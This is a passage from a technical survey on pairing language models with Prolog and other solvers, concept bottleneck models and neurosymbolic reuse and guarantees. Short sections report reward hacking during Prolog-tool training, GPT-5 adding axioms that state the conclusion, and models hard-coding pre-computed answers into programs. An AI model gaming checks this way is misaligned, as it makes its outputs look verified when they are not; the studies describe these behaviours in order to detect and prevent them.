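Each `house` lists a number, a name, a lunch and a colour, and an underscore leaves a value open. `member` matches a description with one of the houses and, on backtracking, tries the others. The query `solve(S)` returns Arnold in house 1 with pizza and white, Peter in house 2 with grilled cheese and red, and Eric in house 3 with spaghetti and yellow.

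Suppose the model's first draft lacks a closing bracket and has `abs(R - Y) = 1` for clue 1. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Prolog can't load the rule and returns a syntax error with a line number.
2. The model reads the message, adds the bracket and runs the program again.
3. The program loads, but Prolog answers "no". A puzzle like this must have a solution, so the translation is wrong.
4. The model runs the clues one at a time and finds that clue 1 always fails. In Prolog, `=` only unifies two terms and does no arithmetic, so `abs(R - Y)` never equals `1`.
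5. The model replaces `=` with `=:=`, and Prolog returns the solution.

Other mistakes get through this loop. If the model translates clue 4 as `Y > L`, meaning "somewhere to the left", Prolog's first answer is still correct. The error shows up only when Prolog is asked for a second answer. It then puts Peter in house 1 and Arnold in house 2, but a proper puzzle has only one solution.

*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) packages the loop as a set of tools that a language model can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and outside software. The model can load a program, run a query, replace a single predicate and request a proof tree. The session stays open between calls, so the model can repair a program without reloading everything. A depth limit stops endless searches, and the model receives a notice when this happens.

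He and Wang measured how much retrying helps. When GPT-4o's code had a syntax error, they returned the error message and asked for new code. On arithmetic problems with large numbers, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised accuracy from 49% to 71% when GPT-4o wrote Prolog without seeing a worked example. On medium-sized house puzzles, accuracy stayed at 43%. The remaining errors on these puzzles were in programs that ran, so there was no error message to send back.

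### An open vocabulary, one hard program

A language model chooses its predicates as it writes, so it can handle a problem that nobody planned for. But it has to make the choices that a programmer makes for a neural predicate. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these choices with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A model could use `passed(S, E)` for a student and an exam, `passed_some_exam(S)` for the student alone, or `grade(S, E, G)` with a rule for which grades count as a pass. All three can be correct, but the second can't record which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent a later sentence about grades.

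Brunello and colleagues therefore treat choosing the vocabulary and translating into a given vocabulary as separate tasks. Fixing the vocabulary first makes sense if several documents have to share predicates. They found no study that evaluates the vocabulary directly. Researchers instead infer that it was adequate when the resulting formulas are correct.

The language model usually writes a single program in which every fact is certain. When a sentence is ambiguous, the model picks one reading, whereas a neural predicate passes on its uncertainty. The solver's answer also provides no gradient for the model's weights. Sampling several programs and counting their answers doesn't give calibrated probabilities, for the same reason that majority votes by a vision-language model don't. In DeepProbLog, a person can check the addition rule once and use it for every image, but here each problem gets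 a new program, which may contain a new error.

### From Logic-LM to current models

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, set the pattern. According to *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), Logic-LM had a language model translate a problem into a symbolic program, ran a deterministic solver, and used a self-refinement step to improve the translation. LINC translated the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic and used a theorem prover to decide whether the conclusion followed. Tests of both systems mostly used short, artificial sentences that are easy to translate.

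In December 2025, He and Wang studied when using a solver is worthwhile by comparing GPT-4o reasoning in words with GPT-4o writing programs. Their hard puzzles came from ZebraLogic, a collection of house puzzles with up to six houses and six attributes.

| | Reasoning in words | Prolog | Python with a solver library |
|---|---|---|---|
| House puzzles, easy | 77.9% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| House puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 44.0% | 62.1% |
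| Arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Textbook science entailment | 81.8% | 27.4% | not tested |

The puzzles have explicit rules and a large search space, which suits a solver, while the science questions need little search but a lot of unstated knowledge. The 54-point gap on the science questions probably overstates the difference, because the model saw no worked example of Prolog for that task. Without such an example, it scored only 15.0% on the hard puzzles.

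Prolog also scored zero on many of the largest puzzles because it ran out of stack memory. The worked example filled in every attribute before testing any clue, and five houses with four attributes can be arranged in 120⁴ (about 207 million) ways. A language model that writes Prolog therefore has to get the order of the search right as well as the meaning of the clues.

Models newer than GPT-4o that reason at length before answering have changed the comparison. Mensfelt and colleagues (June 2026) tested such models on 400 artificial problems that need two to five steps of deduction.

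| | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 98.8% | 849 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 100% | 957 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prolog | 100% | 1,426 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 76.2% | 655 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 99.8% | 1,548 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1, Prolog | 100% | 1,189 | 4.2 |

With Prolog, the weaker GPT-4.1 performed as well as a reasoning model and was faster, while Claude used more tokens without improving. Every generated program loaded on the first attempt, so the experiment did not test the repair loop.

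A second test used 200 problems on which the benchmark's unusual reading of "not" matters. There, a rule with the condition "not dull" applies to anyone whom the stated facts don't call dull, even if other rules derive that they are. The prompt told the Prolog-writing model to record each stated fact a second time and to use the copies for negation (`\+` is the usual Prolog symbol for "not"):

```
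kind(X) :- \+ initially(dull, X).
smart(X) :- kind(X).
```

In one problem from the main test, o4-mini used other rules to derive that Charlie was dull, then concluded that he wasn't smart. Ordinary negation as failure would give the same wrong result. On the 200 problems, the reasoning models fell to 95% and 94%, while the Prolog versions scored 100% and 99%. But the people who wrote the prompt had already solved the hardest part of the translation. The correct answer was "false" in all 200 problems, so a high score could reflect either good reasoning or a tendency to answer "false".

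### Taxes and baggage fees

Laws and company policies suit Prolog because their rules are written down and mistakes cost money. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests how well models calculate income tax in 100 cases from SARA, a benchmark with nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the correct amount to the dollar. If the Prolog program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

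| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |

The cost includes any overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each case without an answer, which is what an average American spends on filing. With Prolog, GPT-5 gave fewer correct answers, but the cost was also lower. It came to $123 per case, of which $92 was for missing answers and about $31 was for errors. Errors in direct answers cost $299 per case, with a 90% interval of plus or minus $288 because a few very large errors dominate the average.

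SARA also comes with hand-written Prolog versions of the statutes. When the researchers supplied these along with similar solved cases, the models only had to translate the facts of each case. Ordinary chat models then did better than reasoning models, although reasoning models did better without the hand-written rules.

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 6,232 tasks on taxes, airline baggage, housing law and immigration appeals. Models had to write the rules as well as the facts. The table shows accuracy on the hard subsets for baggage fees (80 cases) and income tax (35 cases).

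| | Direct answer | Prolog | Prolog with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, o3 | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| Baggage, GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 2.5% | 77.9% |
| Baggage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |
| Tax, o3 | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% |
| Tax, GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Tax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% |

Worked examples raised the baggage-fee scores by far more than the statistical uncertainty of about ten points either way. The baggage policy is the same in every case, so a worked example shows the model much of the program it needs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tax statute is also the same in every case and examples didn't help there. The tax scores are uncertain by about 15 points, so most of the differences between them could be chance.

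On yes/no questions about housing law, Prolog scored between 33 and 47 and direct answers scored between 17 and 32, while guessing would score about 50. The hard subset probably collects questions that systematically mislead models, so Prolog's apparent advantage there is hard to interpret. Across all the tasks, a large share of the errors came from programs that ran but returned a wrong answer.

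### Training a model to call Prolog

Reinforcement learning can train the model without a gradient through the solver. It works like REINFORCE, except that each sample is a whole program the model has written. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on school arithmetic problems. Their best version reached 90% accuracy with up to 20 attempts per problem, stopping at the first program that returned a number. The best version trained to imitate reference programs reached 79%.

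When the reward was based mostly on correct answers, the model learned to solve the problem in words and use Prolog only for the last calculation. Such a program can be correct, but it contains almost none of the reasoning. Mellgren and colleagues treat this as reward hacking. They changed the reward to favour programs that defined their own predicates and used arithmetic constraints, and to penalize programs that simply gave a number. With a prompt that required a named predicate for every number, the share of properly structured programs rose from 50% to 95%, but accuracy fell.

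Dou and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on their legal tasks with imitation and reinforcement learning. It wrote better Prolog but still failed to solve the tasks reliably.

### Programs that run and are wrong

Syntax errors are the least dangerous failures because the solver reports them. Missing common-sense premises are worse. One of He and Wang's science questions asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years. When GPT-4o reasoned in words, it answered "the distance between stars". When it translated the background sentences into Prolog, it included a fact that stars are light-years apart, but its rule for the answer didn't use that fact. The rule looks for a measure of how far an object moves, so it returns `distance_moved`.

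The same program shows how inconsistent names cause trouble. It contains these two facts:

```
classified_by_shape(galaxies).
kind_of(milky_way, galaxy).
```

Prolog treats `galaxies` and `galaxy` as unrelated constants, so no rule can combine the facts to conclude that astronomers can classify the Milky Way by shape. Another fact uses a third name, `milky_way_galaxy`. SWI-Prolog, the most common version, reports an error if a query reaches a predicate that has no clauses, but mismatched constants only make the proof fail. Negation as failure then treats the negation of the unproved goal as true.

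Contracts show how hard it is to decide which premises are missing. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 questions about confidentiality agreements according to strict logic, which changed 109 of the labels. In 71 cases, a conclusion that lawyers would accept didn't follow from the text alone. For example, a clause may allow the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It doesn't follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, unless the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, so a model can't rely on the missing assumptions being obvious.

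Contradictions in the input can also go unnoticed. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, inserted contradictory statements into SARA cases, such as that a couple files both jointly and separately. Four reasoning models that were about 90% accurate or better on clean cases returned the original answer 63% to 76% of the time, without reporting a problem. When the researchers asked the same models only to check the facts, they found 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Prolog alone would not help, since it loads both facts and uses whichever its rules reach first. The program needs an explicit test:

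```
conflict(X) :- files_jointly(X), files_separately(X).
```

A program can also contain an answer that the model has already worked out. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 programs that three open reasoning models wrote in Python, in the planning language PDDL or for the constraint solver Z3. In 85% of cases, the model assigned and tested values before it wrote the program, using 24% of its reasoning tokens to do so. Most programs then computed the answer again, but 9% copied at least part of it from the reasoning. When the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs with a hard-coded answer was correct, compared with 32% of those that searched independently. When the reasoning was right, all 26 hard-coded programs passed the usual test of comparing outputs.

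Instructions not to solve the problem in advance reduced this behaviour by only a quarter. Replacing the values in the problem with placeholders, and giving the program the actual values only when it ran, removed 97% of it without reducing accuracy.

### Checking a translation

Researchers usually check a translation by comparing the solver's answer with a known one. Brunello and colleagues point out that wrong formulas can give the right verdict, as `Y > L` does in the house puzzle. For a stricter test, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to prove a conclusion in one run and its opposite in another, using the proof checker Lean. If both proofs succeed, at least one translation is wrong, unless the premises contradict each other. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs passed Lean's check, and the researchers found no systematic cheating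 when a model wrote the translation and the proof together.

When the translation was fixed before the proof was requested, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. More than half of these simply stated the conclusion. Comparing the two stages reveals such additions. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated premises in the first stage, and the comparison could not detect those errors.

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a language model from adding conclusions by letting it submit facts only for predicates that no rule derives. With the grandparent rule, the model could submit `parent(ann, carl)` but not `grandparent(ann, dora)`, which has to come from the rule. The system also translates each question twice and gives no answer if the results differ.

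On contract questions, checking each fact against the source text removed a quarter of a DeepSeek model's wrong answers on which both translations had agreed, but it left more questions unanswered. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from running a solver, which added up to 35 points on multi-step tests. The extra checks mainly filtered out errors, and they can't catch a misreading that both translations and the checker share.

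Model counting gives a more exact check when a correct reference formula exists. Bortolotti and colleagues use it in auto-nesy-bench (October 2026), a benchmark that supplies all the variables and tests only the translation into propositional logic. The traffic rule from the semantic loss example allows 7 of the 8 combinations of green, clear and forward. The table compares four formulas a model might write for this rule.

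| Formula | Combinations allowed | Valid ones kept | Invalid ones allowed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and clear imply forward | 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 | equal |
| No restriction | 8 | 7 of 7 | 1 | permissive |
| Forward exactly when green and clear | 4 | 4 of 7 | 0 | strict |
| Forward implies green and clear | 5 | 4 of 7 | 1 | incomparable |

Some earlier benchmarks checked only whether a formula has any solution, and all four would pass. That check can miss a formula that is too strict, which matters because Bortolotti and colleagues build the formula into a neural network as a semantic probabilistic layer, and the layer can't override it.

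The language model writes the rules once, before training, and a network learns to supply the facts. This restores the probabilities and the gradient. Bortolotti and colleagues found that strong language models often came close to the experts' formulas, though the quality depended on how detailed the description was. Errors in valid formulas often had little effect on the trained network. A formula that wrongly excludes a combination does no harm unless that combination occurs, so a test on familiar data may miss the error.

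### Whether stronger models still need a solver

Language models are improving quickly at solving search problems unaided. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 extremely hard Sudoku puzzles in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50, using about 51,000 tokens and $1.02 per puzzle. It also solved every puzzle in a set of hard Snowflake puzzles, at 8 cents each. Newer models have come out since.

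Saving tokens is therefore a better reason to use a solver than the limits of what models can do. A model has to write the rules of Sudoku only once, in a few lines, and an exact solver then handles each new grid without using any tokens. Amonkar and colleagues found that when their models worked on meeting-planning problems without a solver, the number of tokens they used rose from about 3,900 on the smallest problems to 11,000 on the largest.

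Giving a model the rules doesn't guarantee that it applies them. In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026), GPT-5.5 received the source code of a set of rules and had to decide whether each of 100 states obeyed them. It rejected all 100, although 50 were legal.

A language model asked to predict a solver's output can give correct answers that its formulas don't prove. Wang and colleagues had models translate contract clauses into logic, then either ran Z3 on the formulas or asked the model what the solver would return. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 74.5% right through Z3 and 83.0% by predicting the result itself. The labels follow strict logic, so Z3 would have been right every time with perfect translations. The model apparently made up for faults in its formulas by drawing on the meaning of the text.

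On tax cases, the solver's advantage shrank as models improved. Jurayj and colleagues tried accepting an answer only if two attempts agreed. With o3, 71% of the accepted answers were correct when both attempts were direct, and 88% when both used Prolog. With GPT-5, two direct attempts agreed on 82 of the 100 cases, and 89% of those answers were correct. A direct attempt and a Prolog one agreed on only 52 cases, and 88% of those answers were correct. Asking GPT-5 directly twice was therefore as reliable as adding Prolog and left far fewer cases unanswered, though its few errors were more expensive.

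## What explicit symbols add in transparency and reuse

Explicit symbols can make a system more transparent and its parts easier to reuse, even when they don't make its answers more accurate. A person can follow how the facts led to an answer and correct any that are wrong, and a predicate trained in one program can serve in another. Both gains require symbols whose meanings match their names, so reasoning shortcuts are the main threat to them.

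### Reading a proof and correcting a fact

Suppose four images, p, q, r and s, show the numbers 38 and 25, and this program adds them:

```
number(T, U, N) :- digit(T, A), digit(U, B), N is 10*A + B.
sum(T1, U1, T2, U2, Z) :-
    number(T1, U1, M), number(T2, U2, N), Z is M + N.
```

T and U stand for the images of the tens and units digits, and `digit` is a neural predicate. The most probable proof looks like this, with each line resting on the indented lines below it:

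```
sum(p, q, r, s, 64)      0.52
    number(p, q, 38)
        digit(p, 3)      0.98
        digit(q, 8)      0.97
    number(r, s, 26)
        digit(r, 2)      0.99
        digit(s, 6)      0.55
    64 is 38 + 26
```

The answer is wrong, and the proof helps locate the error. Three of the four facts are almost certain, while `digit(s, 6)` has a probability of only 0.55. The circuit's derivative is also largest for `digit(s, 6)`, at 0.94, compared with 0.52 to 0.53 for the others. A user who looks at s and sees a 5 can replace the network's output with the fact `digit(s, 5)` and run the program again. The proof now ends in 63, with probability 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.94. The correction required no retraining, and the user can keep the image as a labelled example for later.

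A person can also check the rules without any images. For the car that stops for pedestrians and red lights, a solver can search for a case in which `pedestrian` is true and `stop` is false. It finds none among the four combinations of the two yes/no concepts, so the rules always derive `stop` from `pedestrian`.

Marra and colleagues point out that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network produced the symbols. If a smudge made the 5 look like a 6, the proof wouldn't show that. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) uses the term "symbol correctness" to mean that the network's symbols match the true ones, which a proof can't establish for the facts it uses.

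Proofs also have to be short enough to read. The circuit for adding three-digit numbers has about a million nodes, so a person would look only at the most probable proof, which may account for only a small part of the answer's probability. If the rules acted only as a penalty during training, there is no proof to read. People can also read a program written by a language model, but they have to check new rules for each problem.

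### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Most measurements of the effect of corrections come from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. In these models, one network predicts human-named concepts, such as "striped chest", and a second part, the label predictor, computes the answer from them. Training normally uses labels for both the concepts and the answer. The label predictor is a trained function, often a weighted sum, whereas a neural logic program uses rules.

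In an intervention, a user overwrites a predicted concept, and the label predictor recomputes the answer. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, also uses deliberately wrong values as a test. If wrong concepts hardly change the answer, the model probably gets its information some other way.

Soft concepts make this possible. Suppose two bird species both have striped chests, and the network outputs 0.8 for "striped chest" on the first and 0.9 on the second. Both outputs are correct because they are above 0.5, but the label predictor can learn to choose the second species whenever the output exceeds 0.85. If a user sees a bird of the first species and confirms the stripes by setting the concept to 1, the predictor will switch from the correct species to the wrong one.

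This is information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it through mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept's output Ĉ leaks information about the label Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of the concept. If the two species are equally common, the true concept carries 0 bits about which one is in the picture, and the output carries 1 bit. An output can also leak information about other concepts.

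One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor uses it, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an ad hoc bottleneck. But in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with rounded concepts started far less accurate than models trained with a penalty on extra information, and they improved slowly when users corrected only a few concepts. The accuracy of ordinary soft models dipped partway through a series of corrections, while the models with the penalty improved steadily.

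Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If the two species match on every listed concept, a model without leakage cannot tell them apart. He proposes a second training loss that measures the error after all concepts are set to their true values, so that the model can use extra information and still respond well to corrections.

A logic program with fixed rules is much less prone to leakage because it cannot learn a threshold such as 0.85. An incomplete vocabulary instead directly lowers its accuracy.

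### Corrections that make the answer worse

Even with perfect rules, correcting one fact can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose two images show 3 and 5 and the network reads both as 4. The sum, 8, is right by luck. Correcting the first digit gives 3 + 4 = 7, and correcting the second as well gives 8 again. If the rules are right, correcting every fact they use always leads to the right answer.

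Correcting every concept in a concept bottleneck model does not guarantee a correct label. Many such models have a side channel, a set of unnamed outputs that carry information the concepts miss. Suppose the network often overlooks stripes when a bird faces away, and the side channel encodes the direction the bird is facing. The label predictor can learn that "no stripes, facing away" usually means a striped species. If a user then adds the stripes, the predictor receives a combination that was rare in training, and its answer may get worse.

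Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage: the side channel holds all the relevant information that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information stays in its own output. Verghese and colleagues construct cases that meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as desired, yet correcting the concept raises the expected error beyond any chosen limit. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

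To see how often correcting concepts does harm, they trained models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. An order counted as harmful if the average loss at any point rose above its starting level.

| Training | Harmful orders | Largest rise in loss, on average | Species identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss for full correction | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.2% |
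| The same, plus a penalty for each harmful step | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.1% |

The penalty compares the loss before and after correcting one more concept and is zero unless the loss rises. The 91.2% figure makes the harm seem worse than it was, because it counts even tiny rises and the rises were small. The rises are also averages over many images, so they don't show how often a single user would lose a correct answer. Corrections raised the loss more often when the listed concepts explained less of the label. In practice, people will check only a few of 50 concepts, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026) evaluates corrections under a limited budget.

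### Whether people make better decisions

The experiments above used true concept values in place of human corrections. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people in two studies. In the first, each person classified ten emails as genuine or fraudulent, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

| Help from the model | Accuracy |
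|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Its answer | 81% |
| Its answer and six concepts, such as "time pressure" | 83% |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. But on emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. The concepts apparently helped people notice bad advice. People who could change the concepts did so mainly when the model had them wrong.

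The second study used two similar sparrow species that most people don't know but whose features are easy to see. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts, and especially the ability to change them, can improve decisions if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to recognize and people use the controls. The last condition needs caution because people randomly assigned to the interactive version chose whether to use its controls, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

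Many people who can change a model's concepts never do. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 dermatology specialists and trainees diagnosed skin images, and 104 other people played blackjack with advice from a model. Of those who could change concepts, 7 of the 12 dermatology participants and 23 of the 52 blackjack players ever did. Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often, but accuracy did not improve significantly, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate gain. More agreement is not always good, since trust in the model was sometimes misplaced.

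Researchers also judge learned rules by whether people who learn them perform better without the machine. In 1988 Donald Michie called a system that meets this standard an ultra-strong learner. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Muggleton and colleagues gave the first demonstration of such a system in 2018. Participants couldn't reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply it to new cases when given the definition that an ILP system had learned.

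*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) found that teaching people strategies with a machine-learned theory sometimes lowered their performance on new problems. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) notes that earlier successes in explaining learned programs relied on templates that experts wrote by hand for each domain. The language-model explanations it tested were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for choosing informative examples, though newer models may do better.

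### A trained predicate in a new program

Manhaeve and colleagues trained the digit network on sums of two single digits, then reused it in a program for adding three-digit numbers, changing only the rules. Accuracy fell somewhat because errors compound. A network that classifies pairs of images directly into 19 sums can't be reused this way, because it has no outputs for the 1,999 possible sums of two three-digit numbers.

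With 98% accuracy per digit and independent errors, the network gets about 0.98⁶ = 89% of the sums of two three-digit numbers right.

| Digits per number | Images | 98% per image | 99.8% per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 89% | 99% |
| 10 | 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 200 | 2% | 67% |

The rules neither add nor remove errors, so a predicate that is good enough for one program may be useless in another that calls it 200 times.

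Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, tested whether learned rules transfer too. Their system learned the rules of addition while training its digit network. After preparation with 100 labelled digits, it trained on three-digit numbers and then had to add longer ones. The table gives the share of sums that were entirely correct. DeepProbLog was given the rules of addition, and the two purely neural systems were recurrent networks, one with an external memory.

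| | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% |
| Recurrent network with memory | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 89.7% | 80.9% | time-out |
| Learned rules | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% |

The results for the learned rules correspond to reading about 99.1% of images correctly at all three lengths, so the rules carried over to longer numbers without loss. Liu and colleagues traced most errors to misread digits. However, the results for the network with memory correspond to about 98.6% per image at every length, so it too had learned a procedure that doesn't depend on length. Every system processed the digits from the ones place upwards, so the neural networks didn't have to learn that part of the structure of addition. The symbolic advantage was about half a percentage point per image, which grew to 11 points over 40 images.

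In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pillars, the best move depended only on comparisons between the top disks. Liu and colleagues trained systems on images of puzzles with five disks and tested them on puzzles with seven or nine. Learned rules reached 86.1%, the recurrent network 79.3% and the network with memory 66.7%. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rules, reached 89.0%.

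*Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) took this kind of test much further. It learned digits and rules from sums of up to two digits and was tested on sums of up to 1,000 digits. It also learned to tell whether the number of 1s in a sequence of four images was odd or even, and then got 98.7% of sequences of 20 images right.

In all these tests, each image or pillar was already separate. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) presents DeepObjectLog, which finds the objects itself. It fills slots from an image, estimates how likely each slot is to contain an object and which object it is likely to be, and passes these probabilities to ProbLog. Each training image contained up to three digits, with only their sum as the label. The test images contained combinations of digits absent from training, or more digits than the training images.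 The neural competitors also used slots, but with a learned classifier instead of the program.

| | Familiar combinations | New combinations | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots and simple classifier | 98.9% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 9.8% |
| Slots and transformer | 95.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| Same program, no slots | 90.7% | 35.8% | not possible | not possible |
| DeepObjectLog | 94.3% | 90.0% | 69.7% | 44.1% |

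The simple classifier was best on familiar combinations and nearly useless on new ones, so testing only on familiar data would have led to choosing the wrong system. Rules alone were not enough, since the version without slots also failed. DeepObjectLog's accuracy dropped too much at four and five digits for compounding errors to be the only cause, since they would leave it above 80%. The network evidently had more trouble finding objects in crowded images.

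On images of playing cards, Colamonaco and colleagues then replaced the rules with ones for poker hands absent from training. Accuracy was 72%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, while the version without slots scored below 1%. The neural systems could not be tested because they could only output the hands they had trained on. This is the clearest case of reuse, but it has a limit. The training labels mostly depend on whether cards have equal ranks, so a network can learn to match ranks without learning which rank is which. Such a network would handle a new rule about pairs but might fail on one about aces.

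The digits show a similar gap. On new combinations, DeepObjectLog got 90% of the sums right but only 65% of the objects. The published example program treats an empty slot as a 0, so a network that overlooks a written 0 still gets the sum right. This may explain some of the difference. A program that counted digits would expose the missed 0.

The strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, one of two small vision-language models with seven billion parameters, reached 59.9% on new combinations. Neither model had trained on the task, and both were small, so this result is weak evidence about current models. On COCOLogic, which uses natural photographs, DeepObjectLog was about as accurate as its neural competitors, so its large advantage on artificial images may not carry over to photographs.

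### Labels on software modules

Moving a predicate also means connecting software, and ordinary neural network code makes this error-prone. Suppose a network outputs probabilities in the order red, green, blue, and a rule module expects them in the order green, red, blue. Both use a list of three numbers, so the program runs without an error but gives wrong answers. The same can happen if a module that expects probabilities receives fuzzy truth values.

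DeepLog, by Manhaeve and colleagues, attaches symbols to the inputs and outputs of standard PyTorch modules. Each number in a module's output is labelled with the logical expression it stands for. When a developer connects two modules, DeepLog inserts any conversion they need and checks at run time that the inputs have the expected structure. If the modules form a network without loops, DeepLog can work out all the connections from the labels. A developer can also switch from probabilistic to fuzzy logic without changing the rest of the program, which makes it easier to compare methods.

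The check covers names and types, so it can detect that a rule needs `pedestrian` and no module supplies it, but not that a network outputs `pedestrian` for red lights.

### Guarantees for the whole system

Since the rules always derive `stop` from `pedestrian`, the car can fail to stop for a pedestrian only if the network misses the pedestrian. Therefore

P(no stop | pedestrian) ≤ P(network misses the pedestrian | pedestrian).

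If an answer depends on several facts, the probability of an error is at most the sum of the error rates of those facts, even if the errors are not independent. For six digits with an error rate of 2% each, this limit is 12%, close to the 11% in the example above.

The network's miss rate has to come from tests on labelled images. About 300 random images of pedestrians without a miss are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test images, so a test in daylight does not cover driving at night.

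Marra and colleagues also describe a separate checking layer, often called a shield, that can reject or repair an action before the system carries it out. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment, and on whether its rules capture what people want. A shield can allow for uncertain perception by stopping a car whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%, though this causes more unnecessary stops.

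They write that it is an open research problem to determine when guarantees for individual components extend to a complete system of networks, solvers and other software. Where full certification is not feasible, they suggest probability bounds, certificates for single components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions.
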